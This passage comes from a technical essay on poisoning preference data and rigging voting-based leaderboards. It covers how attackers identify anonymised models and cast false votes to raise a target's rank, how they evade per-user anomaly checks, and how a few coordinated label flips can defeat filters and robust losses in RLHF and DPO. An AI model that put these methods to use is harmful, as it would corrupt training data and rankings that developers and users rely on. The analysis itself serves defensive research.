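If 60% of people prefer the warm answer about the presentation, one dishonest annotator among the five is enough to make the blunt answer the more likely winner. The vote also records 3–2 and 5–0 results identically. A developer could preserve the margin by training on all five labels, but that would also keep the dishonest labels in the data.

### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

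Leaderboards that rank language models are a test of annotator screening, because they fit Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons collected from strangers. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena now also trains a reward model on millions of these votes, so a false vote can become a false label in training data.

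Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that simple software can recognise a chosen model from its writing with more than 95% accuracy. Using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models, they then simulated an attacker on a copy of the leaderboard who voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared.

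| Change in rank | False votes needed | Comparisons the attacker had to request |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 3,127 votes are less than 0.2% of the total. New models' rankings are probably easier to change, since LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* allows a model onto the list after as few as 1,000 votes if its rating has stabilised.

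The attacker in this simulation wastes most of the comparisons, because the target rarely appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. All the models' scores are fitted together, so a vote between any two models can affect the order of others. An attacker can help the target by voting against the model just above it, whichever model that one is compared with. With 20,000 new votes, this strategy raised the target about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on the target. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in the new comparisons. A platform that looks for users who keep voting for the same model would miss this attacker.

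Rankings can be fragile even without an attack. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model on one version of Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, that was two votes out of 57,477, and in both votes one of the two leading models had lost to a far weaker one. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, was much less fragile, since changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 votes out of 3,355.

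### Checking each user's votes

Chatbot Arena's original check compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same two models. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, uses the same method and gives the formula. Each vote gets a p-value, a measure of how surprising it is:

p = (earlier ratings at least as high as this one + 1) / (all earlier ratings + 1)

The platform adds up −2 log p over the user's votes and flags the user if the sum passes a threshold at any of five randomly chosen points in their record. Fifty mildly surprising votes can produce a large sum even though each adds little. The formula is one-sided, so a vote with the lowest possible rating always gets a p-value of 1, however unusual it is.

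In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested the check on 25 normal users and 25 abnormal users, who had entered gibberish or repeated the same prompt, such as "hi", up to a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged one normal user and 13 abnormal users, missing almost half of the abnormal group. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but at this setting that is close to the share of flagged users who were abnormal (13 of 14), not the share of abnormal users who were flagged. None of the abnormal users was known to be trying to manipulate the ranking.

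Huang and colleagues designed a test for deliberate manipulation. It calculates how likely a user's whole sequence of votes would be if the user were honest, then compares that likelihood with those of simulated honest users. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent. It failed against attackers who followed the public ranking in those comparisons, because their votes there looked normal.

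As a remedy, Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores. An attacker who copies the altered ranking then differs from honest users, who judge the answers themselves. Larger changes to the scores make the attacker easier to detect but make the leaderboard less accurate. A developer who collects preference data privately wouldn't face this trade-off, since they have no ranking to publish.

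Min, Pang and colleagues tested three checks:

- **Repeated votes.** Suspending users who gave the same response 100 times in a row removed 80% of the target's gain when the attacker abstained from all other comparisons. Varying those responses avoids the check.
- **Unlikely voting records.** The test by Huang and colleagues detected one version of the new strategy. After the attacker mixed in about 20% ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the target lost less than 15% of its gain. A second version, which needs only the public scores, was hard to detect even without this change.
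- **Unlikely votes.** This filter ignores who voted and discards any vote against a model that the existing scores strongly favour. At the strictest setting, which discards upsets where the favourite had more than a 70% chance of winning, the target still gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten.

The last filter has the same weakness as removing high-loss pairs. If a favourite should win 75% of the time, discarding every upset makes it appear to win every time. The two votes that decided first place in the fragility study were upsets of this kind, so the filter could have changed the leader even without an attacker.

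### Making false accounts expensive

Because a patient attacker can pass these checks, platforms also try to limit how many votes one person can cast. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

(number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of recognising the target

Without protection, the last item makes up most of the cost, at an estimated $440. Logins and limits on votes per account raise the first item. Requiring a new prompt for every comparison raises the second to an estimated $2.20 or so per prompt, because the attacker has to train a new recogniser each time. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place would then cost roughly $450,000.

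That estimate is probably too high. Min, Pang and colleagues trained a single recogniser that identified 25 models with about 79% accuracy on prompts it had never seen, and their attack still worked with such prompts. An attacker with such a recogniser doesn't have to retrain it for every prompt.

Automated bot checks are not enough either. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got a program to submit a vote on the live Chatbot Arena platform despite its bot detection (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking, and it has since worked with them on stronger protection. Huang and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough money could hire people to vote.

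Developers of preference datasets have some advantages over leaderboard platforms because they can verify who their annotators are and decide who labels what. But the leaderboard simulations averaged about 200 votes per possible pairing of models, so the platform could estimate how honest users vote on most pairings. A preference dataset often has one label per pair and, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes, no known correct labels to check annotators against. The developer would have to compare annotators' labels with a reward model's predictions, which the attack may already have distorted.

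### Honest people with unusual opinions

Annotators with minority opinions and annotators with hidden motives both disagree with the majority more often than others do. Removing everyone who disagrees too much would make the data safer from attackers but less representative of the people it should describe. Majority labels are already unrepresentative. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) cites evidence that they match the views of White annotators better than those of Black annotators, who are underrepresented in typical annotation pools.

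In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues measured how often screening removes the wrong people. They used two datasets in which the original researchers had identified spammers, meaning annotators who had failed quality checks. One contained judgements of harmful language by 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. They ranked the annotators with three common methods, all based on some form of agreement with other people's answers, and removed the lowest-ranked.

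On the harmful-language data, two of the methods classified annotators slightly better than a rule of removing nobody, and they did best when they removed only the lowest 2–4%. On the survey, none of the methods ever beat that rule. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators, because removing more moves the average answers away from those of the genuine participants. Under that limit, at most six of the 123 annotators in the harmful-language data could be removed, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would remain. At least 30 of the 40 spammers in the survey would also remain.

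Most spammers answered much like everyone else. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, while the screening methods work better on people who answer at random. A deliberate attacker is unlikely to do either.

Screening annotators for consistency is fairer than screening them for agreement with others, because someone with a rare but stable taste can pass. But in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of these reversals may be improvements, but a developer who screens this way is making a large change to the labels to prevent what could be a small one. An attacker who sticks to a plan would also pass, because their answers would look perfectly consistent.

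*NUTMEG* (2025) answers the objection better by estimating a separate true label for each subpopulation of annotators, so a group that systematically disagrees with the majority doesn't count as unreliable. In simulations, it recovered most of the true labels for both the majority and a minority that had a quarter as much data. It was less accurate for the minority, and the gap matters most for items that few minority annotators have labelled. As spam rose from 0 to 25%, accuracy for the minority fell by 4.2% on average.

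These simulations used spam, which doesn't promote a shared target. Attackers who all promote the same target disagree with the majority systematically, just as an honest minority does. If enough of them joined a small group, a method like this could treat their goal as the group's real preference.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Instead of removing people, developers can give them different weights. One approach adds a reliability parameter c for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model:

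P(A beats B) = σ(c · (r(A) − r(B)))

Some preference models give each annotator a reliability parameter, c. Setting c = 1 gives the ordinary model. An annotator with c = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative c tends to choose the worse output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reviews several studies that use such a parameter. A single c suits annotators who are equally careless on every pair. An attacker who flips 20 labels out of 400 is honest about the other 380, so the estimated c would be high and the 20 false labels would get almost full weight.

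*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method, RGPO, alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each annotator's reliability, then uses the reliability scores to control how strongly each pair affects training. It improved robustness to inconsistent annotators, which is a different problem from defending against annotators who lie selectively.

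Annotators may also lie to bring the final policy closer to their own views, a problem that *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers. Standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. Under this rule, voters can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last, which is essentially how Min, Pang and colleagues raised a model's ranking without voting on it. The strategyproof method aims to reduce the benefit of such lies without paying people to be honest.

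Reliability weighting requires a record of who labelled which pair, and public datasets don't always include one. RGPO used the annotator IDs in MultiPref, but HelpSteer2 has none, so the method treated each annotation's position in the list as if it identified a person. This may make the reliability estimates less accurate.

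## Which features of preference data explain the failures

Training a reward model whose scores are linear in the features is logistic regression, one of the standard methods of classification. Suppose the model gives output y the score θ · ψ(y), and let d = ψ(A) − ψ(B) be the difference between the features of two outputs. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(θ · ψ(A) − θ · ψ(B)) = σ(θ · d)

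Logistic regression uses the same formula to sort an input d into two classes, here "A won" and "B won". The preference version has no constant term, because swapping A and B must change the probability from p to 1 − p. DPO takes the same form when the trained policy and the reference policy are both log-linear. Its margin is then β(θ − θ₀) · d, where θ₀ is the reference policy's parameter vector.

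The loss function alone can't explain why defences fail on preference data. In the Amazon experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the defences on a linear reward model that was mathematically a logistic regression, and both spectral signatures and the loss-outlier defence failed. One possible explanation for the loss-outlier defence's failure is that a flexible network fits every false label individually. The Amazon result counts against this because the linear model couldn't fit even the clean labels completely.

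### Filters fail on classifiers too

The contrast with classification is also weaker than the original papers on defences suggest. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked binary linear classifiers. The attacker could add examples amounting to 3% of the training data and choose their features and labels. The defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class and trained on the rest.

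One of the five filters tested was the loss filter. The other four measured an example's distance from its class average, its distance from that average along the line between the two classes, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and how much of it lay outside the data's main directions of variation.

| Task | Test error on clean data | Test error after the attack, with the most effective filter |
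|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s (MNIST) | 0.7% | Hardly changed |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1.3% | About 8% |
| Spam in the Enron emails | 2.9% | 24% |
| Positive and negative film reviews (IMDB) | 11.9% | 29% |

The attackers got past the filters partly by concentrating the poison in a few places. Each poisoned example had close neighbours, and fitting the whole group could lower the model's loss a good deal. Koh and colleagues prove that this concentration need not weaken the attack. For logistic regression and similar two-class models, copies of two distinct examples, one per class, can match the effect of any larger set that passes a fixed filter, if the region the filter allows for each class is convex.

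The attackers also chose a bad model in advance and added only poisoned examples that had a low loss under it. If training produced a model close to that one, the poison would have a low loss there too and would pass the loss filter. An attack without this step raised the error on the Enron emails to only 10% when the loss filter was used.

Koh and colleagues had more freedom than an attacker who can only flip labels. When they copied existing examples and changed only the labels, the attack was much less effective, and they concluded that attackers seem to need control of the features to do great damage despite the filters. They also designed their attacks to evade the filters, which none of the older attacks they tested could do, because those attacks ignored defences.

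Wu and colleagues changed only labels and didn't design their attacks to evade any defence, but the filters still mostly failed. This may be partly because an attacker who promotes one output by flipping the labels of the pairs most similar to it automatically produces concentrated poison. Koh and colleagues had to build this property into their attacks.

Meta-Sift handled a targeted label flip in classification (cats relabelled as dogs) but was not consistently effective on preference data. This is some further evidence of a performance gap between the two settings, though the datasets, models and amount of training data also differed, so the pair format is only one possible cause.

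### Labels that nobody can check

A reviewer can see that a picture labelled "dog" shows a cat, so even a poor image filter is useful for producing a shortlist for people to check. With preference pairs, a reviewer who disagrees with a label has found only a difference of opinion, so the filter has to identify poisoned pairs without that check.

Subjective labels also create the base-rate problem in language data, where honest choices that look wrong can outnumber the attacker's flips by dozens to one. This probably explains much of the loss filter's failure there, and it also makes annotators hard to screen.

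Honest disagreement can't explain the failures in the other domains. Anyone with the MuJoCo simulator's rewards or the Amazon star ratings could have recomputed the labels and found every flip. The filters didn't use that information, but the MuJoCo labels contained no honest disagreement, and the filters still had little effect in most of those runs.

Classification labels can be subjective too. For example, people disagree about whether a comment is harmful. And some preference pairs contain a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, so a defender can often check which is which. If missing ground truth were the main cause of the failures, filters should do badly on harmful-comment classification and well on pairs of solutions, at least where correctness determines the preference. The closest available test of the second prediction, MuJoCo, doesn't support it.

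### Classes that overlap

Spectral signatures fail because flipping a preference pair only reverses its direction, and clean pairs already point in both directions, so the flipped pair doesn't look unusual. This applies in every domain, whether or not annotators disagree. In ten-class image classification, by contrast, a wrong label puts an image in a class with a quite different average, so the image stands out.

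Two-class classifiers can have the same weakness if their classes overlap. Koh and colleagues' results suggest that overlap matters for other filters too. Their attack hardly affected the digits, which a linear model separates almost perfectly, and did the most damage on the two text datasets. They speculate that the text datasets were easier to attack because they have more features and are harder for a linear model to separate. Four datasets are too few to show which property matters more, and the Enron emails, one of the text datasets, are nearly as easy to separate as the photographs.

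Judged by model error rates, preference datasets are among the harder ones to protect. The linear reward model for the Amazon ratings misranked 8.5% of the test pairs, an error rate between those of the Enron and IMDB classifiers. The reward models that Baumgärtner and colleagues trained on clean chatbot and Reddit data misranked 27% to 28%, more than twice the IMDB error. Some of those errors reflect inconsistent labels, but such labels also make the two classes overlap.

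Overlap doesn't explain every failure. The loss filter can distinguish a pair from its mirror image, but it still failed in MuJoCo, probably because the model had learned the false labels near the target.

### Attacks on a few outputs

An attacker who promotes or demotes only a few outputs barely changes average accuracy. The attacker can also use every flip on the pairs that affect those outputs, which helps explain why so few flips can be enough.

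Attackers have narrow goals in classification too. Koh and colleagues describe a spammer who wants a filter to let through their own emails without changing how it treats anyone else's. They cite earlier work in which about 50 poisoned training examples were enough to cause an error on a single test image. Their own experiments mostly concern the harder task of raising the average error, which requires large changes to the model. Comparing those results with promotion attacks therefore exaggerates the difference between classification data and preference data.

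Defences can also fail when the attacker's goal is broad. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the attacker wanted to replace the whole policy, and noise correction made the damage almost four times as large. Wang and colleagues made answers longer on every topic, and the loss filter undid only part of the change.

In these attacks, as in promotion and demotion, the attacker coordinates the flips by choosing ones that push the model the same way. Anomaly filters and noise corrections work best when errors are independent, and Koh and colleagues reach the same conclusion about classifiers. In the preference experiments that tried both, random flips usually did far less damage than the same number of chosen ones. Coordination therefore accounts for more of the failures than narrow goals do, but it is a property of the attacker, not of preference data. It also does not explain why an attacker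 who can only flip labels can coordinate the flips so easily.

### Scores that rest on few comparisons

Suppose an output has taken part in ten comparisons, won one and lost nine. Suppose also that all its opponents have a score of 0 and that other data hold them there. The output gets the score r at which the model's expected number of wins equals the recorded number:

10 · σ(r) = 1, so r = log(1/9) = −2.2

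An attacker now flips some of the nine losses.

| Losses flipped | Recorded wins and losses | Score | Predicted chance of beating an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 9 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | −0.8 | 30% |
| 4 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 7 and 3 | 0.8 | 70% |
| 8 | 9 and 1 | 2.2 | 90% |

Flipping eight labels turns an output that clearly loses to its opponents into one that beats them by the same margin. In a dataset of 30,000 pairs, eight labels are about 0.03% of the total. Flipping four, or about 0.01%, is enough to bring the output level with its opponents.

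The cost depends on how many comparisons involve this output, and not on the size of the dataset. If an output has taken part in n comparisons, raising its score from −s to s takes

n · (2σ(s) − 1)

flips, which is 0.8n for s = 2.2. Adding another million pairs about other outputs makes the poisoning rate smaller without making the attack any harder.

The attacker also controls most of the labels that bear on this output, but almost none of the dataset. After eight flips, the loss filter, Dr. DPO and rDPO would all work against the one honest label that still marks the output as the loser, because they rely on honest labels being in the majority. That may hold across the dataset but not among the pairs that determine one score.

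Real reward models share parameters across outputs instead of scoring each one separately, so pairs containing similar outputs also affect the target's score. In the MuJoCo experiments, promotion in Reacher and Walker2D succeeded only about half the time even when the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, or 125 pairs. Each movement probably appeared in only one pair, so one flip should have been enough if only direct comparisons counted. The unflipped labels of similar movements probably kept the target's score down.

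What matters is therefore the number of comparisons that involve the target and outputs like it. This also fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of the language-model result, which is that the dataset contains many identical answers. Repetition means that more labels affect an answer's score, but an attacker who can flip most of the labels for all the copies shifts their scores together, and no similar answers with mostly honest labels remain to pull them back. By the formula above, 90 flips could reverse the score of a group with about 112 comparisons. Nobody has counted the comparisons around the actual target, so this only shows that the result is plausible.

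Classification data can contain small groups too. A dataset of animal pictures may include only a few photographs of a rare breed, and an attacker could relabel most of them. Preference data differs in degree, because it has no large class of examples with a shared, well-established label to outweigh a few local errors. In CIFAR-10, the label "bird" applies to 5,000 pictures, and a model learns from all of them what birds have in common. A model can also generalise from preference labels, but each one records only that one output beat another, often in the judgement of a single person.

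This feature fits a wider range of failures than the others considered here. It applies with or without disagreement between annotators, and it explains why both filters and corrected losses can favour the attacker. But it is the least directly tested, because none of the studies has varied the number of comparisons per output while keeping everything else the same.

### Why replacing a whole policy costs more

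The example makes preference training look extremely fragile, but theoretical work on poisoning often finds that attackers need a large share of the data. The two are consistent because the theory concerns a different goal.

Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who wants DPO to produce a particular log-linear policy. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss, summed over all pairs, at the parameters of that target policy. Training on the poisoned data settles at the target only if the flips cancel this gradient exactly. Since one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, the number of flips K must satisfy

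K ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

If the attacker accepts a remaining gradient of length ε, the bound falls to (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β).

When the target policy contradicts most of the data, thousands of clean pairs contribute to g. Suppose their gradients, averaged over a dataset of 30,000 pairs, have length 0.2β. The sum then has length 6,000β, and the attacker must flip at least 3,000 labels, or 10% of the total. If the dataset doubles and the average stays the same, the minimum number of flips also doubles.

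The same reasoning gives the right answer for the single output with ten comparisons. At a score of 2.2, the model predicts nine wins, but the output has only one in the clean data. The gradient with respect to this score is therefore 9 − 1 = 8. Each flip reduces it by 1, so the attacker needs eight flips to bring it to zero. The other 29,990 pairs contribute nothing, because they don't involve this output and already agree with the scores of its opponents.

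Whether the attacker wants to install a new policy or change one output, they have to overcome the clean labels that contradict the target. These may be most of the dataset for a new policy, but only a handful of pairs for one output. A policy that differs from the clean one in a single respect is also close to the clean optimum, where the gradient is zero. Yang and colleagues note that such targets generally take less poisoning to reach, though the attacker also needs pairs whose shifts add up in the right direction.

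Nika et al. studied attackers who add new pairs to an existing dataset and can create a pair with any difference vector. Their proof for RLHF builds on earlier results about poisoning logistic regression. Repetition is enough, as in the theorem by Koh and colleagues, because one successful attack on RLHF consists of many identical copies of a single pair.

For RLHF with one-step outputs such as complete answers, they show that an attacker can reach a target policy with at most about

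(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.28

injected pairs. Here n is the number of existing pairs, ω stands for the parameters of a reward that leads to the target policy, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large reward parameters. If ω has length 1 and λ is negligible, this comes to about seven times the size of the existing dataset.

That is an upper bound, so that many pairs would be enough, but a cleverer attack might need fewer. Yang and colleagues say the result shows that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset, which is stronger than what the bound proves. Nika et al. also derive a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the dataset size, n, from a term that doesn't grow with the dataset, so, as they point out, it is uninformative once the dataset is large enough.

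The argument about flips does give a proportional lower bound for some targets. At the target parameters, an injected pair contributes a gradient of length less than 2β to the DPO loss, so the attacker needs more than ‖g‖/(2β) injected pairs as well. This number grows in proportion to the size of the dataset if the target contradicts a fixed share of the preferences in the dataset, but not if the target concerns one rarely compared output.

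This would explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed a far higher poisoning rate to make a model generally harmful than Wu and colleagues needed to promote a single answer, although the two studies also used different models and measures of success.

### What later training stages add

While a classifier's output is often the final result, a reward model's scores are usually used in further training, which can greatly amplify a small error.

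In the policy that maximises RLHF's penalised objective, raising an answer's score by s multiplies its odds by exp(s/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The eight flips in the example raised a score by 4.4, which multiplies the answer's odds by 81 at β = 1. An answer that had a 1% chance of appearing would then have a 45% chance, or more than 98% at β = 0.5.

Partial defences may therefore achieve less than they seem to. Suppose a defence halves the rise in the score, to 2.2. At β = 0.1, that still multiplies the odds of the attacker's answer by about 3.5 billion, so the ideal policy would give that answer practically every time. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, but the calculation shows why halving the error in the scores need not halve the change in behaviour.

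However, later training stages can't explain why the defences failed in the first place. Wu and colleagues measured the defences' effect on the reward model, before any reinforcement learning. DPO has no separate reward model, and the loss filter, spectral signatures and noise correction have failed on it too.

A later stage can even protect the model. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, PPO resisted poisoned preferences better than DPO. Nika et al. instead conclude from their bounds that DPO becomes less susceptible than RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. Their analysis assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the poisoned reward, even if that policy relies on answers the model would hardly ever write. In practice PPO may never sample those answers, which could explain the disagreement.

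This amplification can also happen with classifiers. If a company uses a classifier's scores to rank posts or select training data for another model, a small error in one score can change what people see or what the next model learns.
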